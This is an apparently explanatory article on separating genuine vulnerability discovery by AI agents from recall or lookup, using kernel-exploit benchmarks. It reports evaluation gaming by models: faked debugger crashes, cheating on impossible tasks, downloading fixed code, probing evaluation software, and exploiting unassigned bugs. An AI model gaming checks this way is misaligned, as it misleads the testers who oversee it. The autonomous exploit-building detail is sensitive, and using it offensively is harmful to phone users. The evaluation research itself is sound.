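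The agents still had some help, because the researchers gave each specialist five or six documents that they had collected from the web and chosen for relevance to "the specific vulnerability at hand". That phrase could mean a type of flaw, in which case the documents supplied general knowledge, or the particular flaw in the test, in which case they could have contained part of the answer. The first reading fits the specialists' roles better.

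*AutoPentest* (2025) makes the stronger criticism that the prompts included each flaw's official CVE description. This criticism seems to concern an earlier version of the study, because the paper cites 15 flaws and a 53% success rate. The published version covers 14 flaws and gives the descriptions only to a comparison agent.

Rohlf also saw little evidence in 2024 that models could exploit complex flaws, but that judgement is now out of date. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of their 898 known flaws, excluding runs that only reproduced a public exploit.

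### When is remembering legitimate?

A model should be free to use general knowledge about kernels when it looks for bugs. For the timer bug in the imaginary Plum protocol, a model may know that a programmer should stop a record's timers before freeing it, which would help it with any protocol. It may instead remember that Plum's closing routine had this bug and that a certain commit fixed it. That memory helps only with Plum, so a correct answer based on it isn't evidence of how the model would do on a bug nobody has described.

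Many cases lie between these two. The model might recall the fix for the same mistake in the older Damson protocol, or it might recall a mailing-list complaint that Plum's timers were unreliable. Human experts routinely use such background, and few people would say it disqualifies their discoveries. A single answer can also combine memory and reasoning, for example if a model recalls that a function was once faulty and then works out why.

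Discovery is hard to distinguish from recall even in principle, because models learn general rules from particular examples. A model trained on text about hundreds of timer bugs may have learned a rule about timers and also memorized some of the bugs. Its answer may not show whether it used the rule or a memorized bug.

Whether recall is a problem also depends on what the answer is for. Compagna notes that human developers rely on things they have seen before, and counts recall as cheating only because the benchmark was meant to measure reasoning about the code. An administrator repairing an old kernel has no reason to care whether the model remembered the fix or worked it out. But a remembered fix is weak evidence that the model can find new kernel bugs, because a new bug has no published fix to remember.

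## How do testers rule out recall and lookup?

Before testers can credit a model with finding a bug, they have to make sure the answer is neither in its training data nor in anything it can reach during the run. No single control reliably does both, because a model may remember a bug even when the test machine is offline, and it may find a recent bug through web search.

### Bugs the model cannot have read about

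Testers most often control for recall by using bugs that became public after the model's training cutoff. They have to date each bug by its earliest public trace, which may appear well before its CVE number.

For example, the ipset bug's crash report and fix were public about three weeks before its CVE number. A model with a training cutoff between those dates could have been trained on both, but a tester who relied on the CVE date would count the bug as new to the model.

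Tests that use bugs from after a model's training cutoff also go out of date, because each new model tends to have a later cutoff than the last. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Live-kBench, a benchmark that collects new kernel crashes from syzbot every week and tests whether agents can repair them. Even then, outside testers usually have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date.

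Bugs that the tester has never published are safer because a model can't remember them or find them online. Heelan used one as a benchmark. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, adds private tasks to its version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must exploit known flaws in server software. But keeping tasks private does not guarantee that a model does what the tester intended. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. According to Hamin and Edelman, it instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

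Unpublished kernel bugs are also scarce. Keeping one secret for testing leaves users exposed, and somebody else may publish it before the test. If the model runs on a company's servers, the test discloses the bug to that company.

Some testers keep only the answers secret. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if known vulnerabilities in software components are exploitable. The agents may read about the vulnerabilities online, but the benchmark's security experts wrote the correct verdicts, and no public source contains them. This method would not work for a test of discovery, where the public description of the bug is the answer.

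### Cutting off lookup

Testers have to restrict the network itself, because agents can reach the web through general programming tools even when the search tool is switched off. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called CTFusion, in which web search raised an agent's score on hacking puzzles from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the submitted answers came from published solutions, but some of the improvement may have been legitimate, since a search also turns up manuals and general advice.

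*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter setup, in which Anthropic's model ran in a container, a sealed-off software environment, with no connection to the internet or other systems. K-Repro also worked offline. But an offline agent cannot install tools it needs. Testers could provide a copy of a package server frozen before the fix, since a live one would let the agent download repaired code, as o3 did in CAISI's tests.

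All of this assumes the agent stays inside its restrictions. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute classed behaviour such as attacking unrelated systems and probing the evaluation software for the solution as cheating. Kernel tests are especially exposed to this because the task itself may be to break out of restrictions on a Linux machine. Testers should therefore keep the answers off any machine the agent might take over.

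The source code needs similar treatment. *VEX-Bench* gives agents a single snapshot of the code with the version history removed, so they cannot read later commits. For the kernel, this also removes legitimate evidence that a human auditor would consult, such as old commit messages that explain why a check exists. Testers could instead keep the history up to the chosen date and delete everything after it. Neither method helps if a repaired copy of the code is elsewhere on the machine, as happened with the Python library Mako.

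### Probing for memory

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on known material, rather than trying to keep that material away from the model. One way is to alter the code while keeping the flaw. With the imaginary Plum protocol, the tester could change all the names, reorder the routines and rewrite the comments, but leave the timer running after the connection closes. Removing these cues hinders a model that recalls a report about Plum's closing routine much more than one that follows what happens to the timer.

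A lower score on the altered code does not prove that the model relied on memory, because code without clear names may be harder to understand. The tester can check this by altering some bugs from after the cutoff in the same way. If the score falls just as much on those, memory is not the reason. An unchanged score does not rule out memory, because a model might recognise a distinctive routine by its structure. The tester also has to confirm that the altered kernel still compiles and crashes.

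Testers can also make the reverse change, repairing the flaw and leaving everything else alone. If the model still reports that Plum's timer uses freed memory, it did not get this from the code in front of it. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic used a related idea when they built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. Both tests detect answers that honest work could not have produced, though that experiment measured cheating rather than memory.

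A tester can also ask about the bug without showing any code, for instance with a question about what flaws people have found in Plum's closing routine. If the model names the timer and quotes the fix commit, it has almost certainly read about the bug. If it only suggests that a timer might outlive its connection, it may be guessing, since this is a common mistake. Asking the same question about protocols without the bug would show how often the model makes that guess.

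A model that cannot answer a question about a bug may still have memorised it, since seeing the code could prompt recall that the question alone did not. A model that does know about the bug might have found it anyway. *VEX-Bench* reports checking whether models had memorised the proposed code changes from which its tasks came, and found no meaningful evidence that they had. This is reassuring, but a test that draws out no memorised material is always weaker evidence than one that does.

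### Reading the log

The full log of a run is the best evidence of whether a model looked up the answer, but it can be too long to read. CAISI had so many logs that Hamin and Edelman thought people could not feasibly review them all, and they warn that spot checks may miss cheating because it is rare. They used language models to search the logs and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. ExploitGym also uses an agent to read successful runs and reject those that only reproduced a public exploit.

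Searching logs for suspicious commands does not work well. Milner and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 hacking puzzles, each hiding a secret string, or "flag". They first tried a simple program that found where the flag appeared and used keywords to classify the command that produced it. The program raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that models had obtained through a real attack and 29.0% of those not supported by a real attack, so its alarms barely helped to tell the two apart. A command used for legitimate analysis in one run can be used to read an exposed answer in another.

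The full method reconstructs the order of events and checks whether an attack on the target came before the flag. Depending on the benchmark, between 62% and 87% of recovered flags were backed by a demonstrated exploit. Much of the shortfall was unrelated to recall, because a flag can be left exposed on the target. Human reviewers also examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled 9.

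Recall is harder to detect in a log than lookup because a model can remember something without running a command. Occasionally a model mentions the source it remembers. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux kernel flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, including for CVE-2024-1086. A model that used a walkthrough from memory without mentioning it might leave a log that looks like quick, competent work.

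### Comparing success before and after the cutoff

Since recall is so hard to see in a single run, testers often look for it across many. They divide a set of known bugs by the model's training cutoff and compare the success rates. If the model solves *s*₁ of *n*₁ older bugs and *s*₂ of *n*₂ newer ones, its success rates are *p*₁ = *s*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *s*₂/*n*₂, and the gap is

*p*₁ − *p*₂.

Memory should raise only the first rate, so a positive gap is a sign of recall. With few bugs, a gap can also arise by chance. An approximate 95% interval, which would include the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments, is

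(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

Suppose a model reproduces 30 of 50 older bugs (60%) and 20 of 50 newer ones (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 9.8 points, so the 95% margin is 19 points either way and the gap could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 39 points. This suggests that there is some gap but leaves its size very uncertain. To narrow the margin to 5 points at these success rates, the tester would need about 740 bugs in each group, whereas Pu and colleagues had only 100 usable kernel bugs in total.

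Something other than memory may cause even a clear gap. Newer bugs may be harder to find because people and fuzzers found the easy ones first. Older parts of the kernel also have more tutorials and documentation, which help a model understand the code without revealing any particular bug. According to Milner and colleagues, CTFusion found that agents solved 14.4% of puzzles in a reused collection but only 6.3% in live competitions. Contamination could explain this difference, but the live puzzles could also have been harder.

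To tell whether a model does worse on newer bugs because it can't recall them or because they are harder, testers can check that the older and newer bugs are similar in type and complexity. They can also run two models with different training cutoffs on the same bugs. If bugs became harder in 2025, both models should do worse on that year's bugs. If recall is responsible, each model should do worse on bugs from after its own cutoff.

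Huang and colleagues report that, on Live-kBench, agents' patches were equivalent to the developer's up to 25% more often, in relative terms, for kernel bugs fixed before the cutoff than for those fixed after it. Given ten attempts per bug, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the developer's fix for 33.0% of the older bugs (72 of 218) and 26.3% of the newer ones (83 of 316), a gap of about 7 points. The formula gives an interval of −1 to 15 points for this gap, so chance could account for it.

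Recall is still a plausible explanation. On the same ten attempts, Gemini's advantage on older bugs was only 3 points when a patch merely had to stop the crash. A model that remembered the developers' fixes would probably have a bigger advantage in matching them than in stopping the crash, as Gemini did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also matched more of the older fixes, but it had the same cutoff and worked on the same bugs, so both models could have benefited if the older bugs were easier. However, the researchers found that the developers' fixes were similar in size for older and newer bugs.

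The testers divided the bugs by the date of the fix, although syzbot publishes a crash before anyone repairs it. That is reasonable for a test of repair, in which the agent receives the crash report anyway. In a test of discovery, the crash report would reveal part of the answer, so the bugs should be divided by the date of the report.

A model may have memorised some answers even if it does equally well on older and newer bugs. If it solved 3 of 50 older bugs only because it remembered them, its success rate on the older bugs would rise by just 6 percentage points, which is probably too little to detect in a test of this size. The effect of memory could also be hidden if the newer bugs were easier. Because the comparison uses averages, testers cannot use it to determine whether the model remembered the answer to any particular bug.

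### What CyberGym found

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a much larger set of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The bugs became public between January 2017 and April 2025 and came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs much as syzbot fuzzes the kernel. In the main task, an agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. CyberGym therefore measures whether agents can reproduce known bugs, mostly in ordinary application software.

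The researchers compared four models that each had more than 50 bugs dated after the model's cutoff. The gaps and intervals below are calculated from the researchers' counts using the formula above.

| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Gap in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | −0.6 | −8 to 7 |
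| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 4.1 | 0 to 8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | −0.2 | −5 to 5 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | −0.4 | −3 to 2 |

Three of the models did slightly better on the newer bugs. GPT-4.1 did worse, but two standard tests gave probabilities of 0.13 and 0.11 for a difference at least that large arising by chance, both above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The researchers concluded that contamination had limited impact.

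They also checked whether the newer bugs were harder, using the length of the input that OSS-Fuzz had found for each bug. Length is a useful measure of difficulty because GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of the bugs with inputs shorter than 10 bytes, but only about 5% of those with inputs between 100 and 1,000 bytes. The older and newer groups had very similar distributions of length, so a difference in difficulty probably did not hide a large effect of memory, although length does not capture everything that makes a bug hard.

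CyberGym is good evidence that these four models did not owe most of their success to memory, but the models solved so few bugs that it is much weaker evidence that memory made no difference. GPT-4.1's success rate was more than 40% lower on the newer bugs, and the data cannot show whether that was due to chance. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the interval includes a gap of 7 points, which is over half of its success rate on older bugs.

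The main task may also understate how much memory could help, since the agent already receives a description of the bug. In a harder version, GPT-4.1 received only the code, so remembering where a bug was should have been a great advantage. Yet it reproduced the same share of the newer bugs (5 of 142) as of all the bugs, 3.5%. This is better evidence against recall than the main result, although it rests on only five successes.

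The comparison could not have detected lookup, because reports of the newer bugs were also online. In one published run, the agent installed a missing tool with the system's package manager, so its machine apparently had some network access.

Repeating the test on newer models requires newer bugs. CyberGym's latest bug became public on 21 April 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff could have read about every bug in it. Anthropic and other developers have used CyberGym in the safety reports they publish with new models, but the 2025 result is little evidence that those models solve the tasks without recall.

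### Searching the record after a find

If the model was looking for new bugs rather than working on known ones, the tester has to search the mailing lists, commits and crash reports afterwards for any earlier trace of the bugs it found.

If one of those traces was published between the model's training cutoff and the run, the model could have used it only by looking it up, which an isolated machine prevents. A trace published after the run is irrelevant, and will often be the fix that resulted from the model's own report.

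Testers may also need to prove the date of a find. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published checksums of reports and exploits that they could not yet reveal, much as participants in Google's kernelCTF bounty do. The researchers acknowledge that a checksum proves nothing about the contents. It also doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

A search for words such as "vulnerability" will miss many earlier fixes. Even among the 100 exploited kernel bugs that Pu and colleagues studied, 13 had fix messages that did not mention a triggerable problem. A searcher has to look at changes to the faulty function and compare the code.

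Testers can also run crashing inputs on the latest version of a program. In the CyberGym experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed programs after the original bug had been fixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran these on the latest versions, where 35 still caused crashes. After removing duplicates by hand, they counted 9 previously unreported vulnerabilities. A crash in the latest version shows that the bug isn't fully fixed there, but someone may already have reported it, and a public search can't find reports that maintainers are keeping confidential.

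### Are zero-days a clean test?

Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should avoid most of these difficulties by judging models on bugs that nobody knew about. Most of Anthropic's existing benchmarks had become too easy for Mythos Preview, and tests on known bugs made it hard to tell new abilities from cases where the model "simply remembered the solution". No description of a previously unknown bug can have been in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". They also ran the model in an isolated container, which ruled out web search.

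Recall is hard to rule out when a bug is already known, as Anthropic's own results show. One of the two exploits that its report describes in detail is for the ipset bug, and u1f383's account of how to exploit that bug was already public. The researchers concede that Mythos Preview might have drawn on prior knowledge, but they doubt it because its exploits for new bugs were just as sophisticated. That comparison is reasonable evidence of the model's general ability, but it does not show how the model produced the ipset exploit. Outsiders also could not check the comparison when the report appeared, because most of the exploits for new bugs were still secret.

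The argument for zero-days is valid if the bugs really were unknown, which can be hard to establish for the kernel because its public record is enormous.

Silently fixed bugs are the clearest threat. If a developer removed Plum's bug while tidying up the code, the model may have trained on the repaired version, and a tester who gives the model an older stable kernel may mistake the bug for a zero-day. Using the latest mainline kernel removes most of this risk because it includes every fix that developers have already merged. The model might still have seen an unmerged patch on a mailing list, or a repaired copy of the same code in another project.

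This test works even if someone has already reported the bug, as long as the model could not have read the report. A confidential report could not have helped the model, but a public, unexplained syzbot crash in Plum could have pointed it to the bug's location, though not its cause.

A model may also find a variant of a bug it remembers. If it remembers the Damson fix and finds the same mistake in Plum, Anthropic is right to count the discovery as genuine. How much skill it took depends on how similar the two protocols are. If a developer copied Plum's closing routine from Damson almost line by line, the model would need to do little more than match text. If the two share only a general design, the model would need to understand the mistake well enough to recognise it in unfamiliar code. Carlini and colleagues note that most human researchers also reuse known classes of vulnerability, so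 it would be odd to disqualify a model for doing so. But a count of zero-days does not separate easy variants from hard ones.

Zero-days also make it difficult to measure how often a model fails. With a set of 100 known bugs, a tester can see which ones the model missed. But nobody knows how many bugs remain in the kernel, so testers can't calculate what share of them a model missed. They can instead report how much effort a search took and what it found. For example, Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, another operating system, which produced a serious 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings. Such figures can be used to compare models, as long as each searches the same code with a similar budget.

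Wang, Shi and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 found 22 confirmed zero-days and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common. GPT-5 had also done better on CyberGym's known bugs, solving 22.0% of a 300-bug sample, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.4% of the full set. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the same ranking on both tests suggests that a well-controlled test on known bugs can measure more than memory.

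## What do tests on known kernel bugs measure?

A test on a known bug always gives the model part of the answer, and its score means little unless readers know which part. Three studies from 2026 each set a different task. In one, the model gets the fix and has to produce a crash. In another, it gets the crash and has to write an exploit. In the third, it gets the fix and has to write an exploit that works on a phone.

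### From a fix to a crash

Pu and colleagues gave their agent, K-Repro, each bug's fix commit and up to ten hours to write a program that crashed the unpatched kernel. The bugs came from Google's kernelCTF bounty program, so human researchers had already exploited all of them. Of the 116 cases released by late November 2025, Pu and colleagues kept the 100 whose fixes were in the mainline kernel and whose vulnerable kernels booted in their setup.

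A run succeeded if the agent's program caused any kernel crash, because a script cannot easily tell whether two crashes have the same cause. An agent could therefore pass by hitting a different bug or by damaging the kernel through the debugger. The researchers found four cases in which agents faked crashes by using the debugger to change kernel memory or call kernel functions directly, and they counted these as failures. They also checked every success in the stronger model's main run by hand to confirm that the crash came from the right bug. For the other runs, they relied on a script with rules for detecting the same kind of cheating, so those figures are a little less certain.

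A newer benchmark, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), tests agents on intermediate steps towards an exploit in Linux and Windows kernels. Its checking software inspects the kernel's internal state for an exact target chosen for that run, so an accidental crash does not count as success.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, set to reason at length, reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs. The standard GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, reproduced 47. The average Codex Max attempt, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost $4. In a second run on all 100 bugs, Codex Max reproduced 52. The two runs together covered 63 bugs, a third attempt at the remaining ones added one more, and further attempts added none. Success on some bugs evidently depends on chance, but about a third seem to be beyond this agent even with repeated attempts.

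Races were the hardest bugs to reproduce. The stronger model reproduced 7 of 24 races (29%), compared with 49 of 76 other bugs (64%). Among the other bugs, it reproduced 13 of 15 out-of-bounds errors but only 36 of 60 use-after-free and double-free errors (a double free releases the same block of memory twice). To trigger an out-of-bounds error, an agent mainly has to work out which value exceeds which limit, whereas for a use-after-free it has to follow an object through several operations that create, free and reuse it.

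When the agent failed, it was rarely because it could not reach the faulty code. The stronger model set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at a chosen line, in 29 of its failed runs, and in all 29 the kernel reached at least one of them. More often, the agent misunderstood the bug. Pu and colleagues examined 13 bugs that had a public explanation and that the agent never reproduced in any setting. In 8 cases the agent's analysis was wrong or incomplete, in 2 it could not hit a very short timing window, and in 3 the test environment was at fault. One fix mentioned only one type of kernel object, so the agent kept trying to corrupt that object, but the bug damaged a related one.

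To test how much the developers' explanations helped, the researchers removed the commit messages and left only the changed code. The stronger model's score fell from 56 to 39, far more than the difference between its two ordinary runs, and the weaker model's fell from 47 to 36. Scores hardly changed for the 13 bugs whose messages did not mention a triggerable problem. The agent could often work from code alone, but a good part of its success depended on the developers' descriptions of the bugs.

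K-Repro had no internet access, so the main remaining worry was recall. Pu and colleagues compared bugs by the date of the fix:

| Model | Fixed before the training cutoff | Fixed after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (59%) | 22 of 42 (52%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |

The older and newer groups contained nearly the same shares of races and of each type of memory error, so a difference in difficulty probably did not hide a large effect of memorisation. Neither gap was statistically significant, but the approximate 95% interval for the stronger model's gap runs from −13 to 26 points, so memorisation could still have helped substantially with the older bugs. The 22 successes after the cutoff are more informative, because the model reproduced about half of the newer bugs and could not have memorised their fixes or the exploits that followed.

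The agent, K-Repro, also did well compared with a conventional fuzzer. SyzDirect, which steers its random operations towards the code changed by a fix, reproduced 42 of 100 syzbot bugs in its developers' own tests, and took almost 12 hours on average when it succeeded. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of those bugs, and K-Repro reproduced 57 of them in an average of 17 minutes. That is more than SyzDirect reproduced, even if the 15 missing bugs are counted as failures. However, syzbot publishes the programs that trigger its crashes, so recall could have helped K-Repro more here than in the kernelCTF test.

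### From a crash to an exploit

ExploitGym tests the step after K-Repro. The agent is given an input that triggers the bug and has to use it to take control of the system. Wang and colleagues assembled 898 tasks: 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The kernel bugs came from kernelCTF and syzbot. KernelCTF entries include complete exploits, so people working with agents reduced each exploit to a program that only triggers the bug and removed exploitation details from the description.

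In a kernel task, the agent's code runs in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine. A flag sits on a disk that the code can read only by gaining control of the kernel. The agent must submit the flag, and a second model must then conclude from the log that the agent used the assigned bug rather than an easier one or a public exploit.

Wang and colleagues tested these judges on 58 runs that two of the researchers had classified by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on all 58, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, Claude approved an exploit that used the wrong bug. A Claude agent was the only judge of the runs Anthropic did, so the total for Mythos Preview may be slightly too high.

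The agents could reach servers for installing packages and build tools but no other websites, so they couldn't look up published exploits. They could still reproduce published exploits from memory, and the judge would catch this only if it recognised the copying.

The main test had a two-hour limit and ran with some standard defences off. In the kernel, address randomisation was off and ordinary users could create user namespaces. The researchers then reran the successful tasks with the defences on.

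| Model | All tasks (898) | Kernel tasks (193) | Kernel tasks, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did best overall, but GPT-5.5 did best on the kernel. Each model had only one attempt per task, and a difference of 10 bugs out of 193 is just small enough to be due to chance. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same runs, describes Mythos Preview as one of only two models able to "frequently develop kernel exploits". It succeeded on 6% of the kernel tasks, which is frequent only compared with the older models. Cheng and colleagues report that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues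 report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, which could have affected the ranking.

These success rates probably understate what the models could do. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Some of the bugs may also be impossible to exploit, since not all of them have a known exploit. However, the researchers had special access to models without their usual safety filters. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts.

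Many flags came from bugs that the agents had not been given. Across all 898 tasks, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them by an unintended route, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them by an unintended route. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug was not exploitable and looked for another by reading other code or even by fuzzing. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that agents can discover vulnerabilities independently. The models may well have worked out some of these bugs for themselves. But the test programs were old versions, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may already know about other flaws in old software. Somebody would have to check each bug against the public record and the model's training cutoff to know how many were rediscoveries and how many were recall.

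### What later scores add

Newer models score much higher on ExploitGym than those in the original test, where Mythos Preview scored 17.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 13.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for the model of that name, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.4% for Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own two models, but reports that they worked fast enough for this to make little difference.

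OpenAI's announcement does not report kernel tasks separately. Astra's score corresponds to about 381 successes, and the benchmark has 705 tasks outside the kernel, so Astra could have reached that score without exploiting a single kernel bug. It very probably exploited many, given how its predecessors did, but how much it improved on their kernel results is unknown.

OpenAI was itself concerned that "exposure to historical software vulnerabilities" might have affected the scores. The clearest reason for concern is that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test on V8, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench is meant to be harder. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes it as harder because more defences stay on and the agent learns less about the bug. The choice of bugs may explain part of the gap. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs from a public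 list called the V8 Exploit Tracker, while ExploitGym includes many bugs that nobody is known to have exploited.

OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026 to check whether memory affected scores. Astra scored 39.0% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 78.5% on the original, scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length. Drops this large would be expected if the models remembered the older bugs, but the newer test also requires exploits that work on official Chrome releases, and some of its bugs may not allow one, so the scores do not show how much of the drop was due to memory. Astra's 39.0% is still the better guide to what it can do with a bug that has only recently become public. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the maintainers.

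### From a fix to an exploit on a phone

Shehada and Qian, who had both worked on K-Repro, combined the two tasks and made them more realistic in *Aftershock* (2026). They tested whether an agent given only public Linux fixes could take over Android phones that had not yet received those fixes.

The selection began with 10,301 kernel CVEs from January 2024 to September 2026. A simple filter removed bugs in code that an ordinary Android app could not reach, which left 1,233. A language model then discarded bugs that could not corrupt memory or leak information, which left 612. Further checks removed bugs that were absent from recent Android kernels or that an app could not reach there, which left 152 candidates.

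For each candidate, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received the fix, its commit message and the source of an affected Android kernel, but no program that triggered the bug and no advice on exploitation. It first had to trigger the bug from an ordinary app on a virtual phone and provide evidence linking the result to the bug that the fix addressed. If it succeeded, the researchers asked it to build an app that gained root access. The agent had administrator rights on its test phone to help it study the bug, but the finished app had to work without them.

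An automatic evaluator tested each app instead of relying on the agent's own report of success. It installed the app on a freshly started virtual phone that the agent could not access, with Android's normal defences on. To pass, the app had to gain root, turn off enforcement of SELinux (the system that restricts what Android apps may do), and read a secret that the evaluator had just created. Another model then reviewed the app and the log to check that the exploit used the assigned bug.

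The agent reproduced 38 of the 152 bugs and produced verified exploits for 17. Its 25% reproduction rate is well below K-Repro's 56%, but permission restrictions blocked more than 60% of the failed attempts, and disabled kernel features blocked roughly another 20%. In those cases the agent had usually discovered that an app could not reach the bug after all. Of the 21 bugs it reproduced without a verified exploit, the agent reached the spending limit of $1,250 per bug on 16 and gave up on 5. With a larger budget, it would probably have produced more exploits.

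Successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321, counted from the start of reproduction. Including screening and failed attempts, the 17 verified exploits cost $28,770, or $1,692 each. The total excludes later work to make the exploits more reliable and adapt them to other kernels.

Most of the exploits were reliable. Shehada and Qian ran each one ten times on fresh virtual phones, and the median exploit worked nine times. Two were unreliable, with one working three times and the other only once. The agent also adapted exploits for nine of the bugs to real Google Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and they succeeded on 12 of 14 combinations of bug, phone and Android version.

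To limit lookup, the researchers disabled web search and allowed connections only to the model service and package servers. Open package servers matter less here than in a test of repair, because the agent already had the fix. Recall is harder to rule out. People had published exploits for 10 of the 38 reproduced bugs before the experiment. The agent exploited 7 of those 10, compared with 10 of the other 28 (36%). It may have remembered something about the published exploits. But a published exploit also proves that a bug is exploitable, and some of the other 28 may not be, so the success rate on the 10 would probably be higher even without recall. Shehada and Qian did not compare results before and after the model's training cutoff, which might have helped separate the two explanations.

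The best evidence of the model's ability is therefore the 10 exploits for bugs that had no known public exploit to copy. The model may still have read about those bugs, and the researchers gave it the fixes.

### How much of the answer does each test supply?

| | K-Repro | ExploitGym | Aftershock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns about the bug | The fix and its commit message | A description and a triggering program | The fix and its commit message |
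| What the agent has to work out | How to trigger the bug | How to gain control with it | How to trigger it from an app and gain control |
| What counts as success | A kernel crash | A flag, captured through the assigned bug | A root exploit that works on a fresh machine |
| Best kernel result | 56 of 100 | 22 of 193 | 17 of 152 |

The percentages in the last row are not comparable. Aftershock's 11% is arguably the most impressive, because its agent did the most work for each success and faced a phone's full defences.

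None of these agents had to find the bug. A fix points to a few lines in a kernel of more than 30 million. ExploitGym withholds the fix but provides a program that crashes the kernel, which points to much the same code, and for syzbot bugs the description includes the crash log. The tasks also revealed that a bug existed. A model searching for new bugs has to determine whether code is faulty at all, and most code isn't. A model that flagged every function would send maintainers a flood of false reports, but it would not be penalized for this in a test where every task contains a real bug.

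*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to a fix helps agents exploit a flaw. The agents worked on compiled programs, with no source code and no description of the flaw. On a set of 20 tasks, they succeeded 10% of the time when given only the vulnerable program, and 25% when also given the repaired program for comparison. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate. A fix in source code, with a message explaining it, should help considerably more than a repaired compiled program.

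By contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests discovery by giving agents an unmodified Windows kernel, most of a day and no hint of where any bugs are. It counts only bugs that the testers can reproduce. The agents found 146 defects that were still present after nine more months of updates, so they could not have taken them from a fix in those updates. Not every defect is a vulnerability, but the agents had to find the faulty code themselves.

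Success with known bugs is still some evidence about discovery, because working with known bugs and finding new ones both require a model to follow how the kernel handles memory across many functions. Failure is weaker evidence, because someone can spot a race by reading the code without managing to trigger it. K-Repro's poor results on races therefore do not show that models would overlook races when searching for new bugs.

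### Why the skill matters before users update

Attackers can use an old bug against targets that have not installed its fix. Shehada and Qian traced their 17 exploited bugs through Google's updates and found that a fix took a median of 181 days to get from the Linux kernel to a Pixel phone, while a typical exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time. The 181-day median covers only eight combinations of bug and phone. Nine others still had no fix when the study ended, after a median wait of at least 154 days, so the typical delay is probably not much shorter than 181 days.

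Google's release branches of the Android kernel usually received a fix much sooner, after a median of 21.5 days among those that received one during the study. Most of the delay was in getting fixes from those branches to phones. Regular kernel updates did not necessarily help, because a phone could stay on an older branch that lacked the fix. Google's monthly security bulletins had mentioned only 3 of the 17 bugs, so phone makers who relied on them would not have known that the other 14 were urgent.

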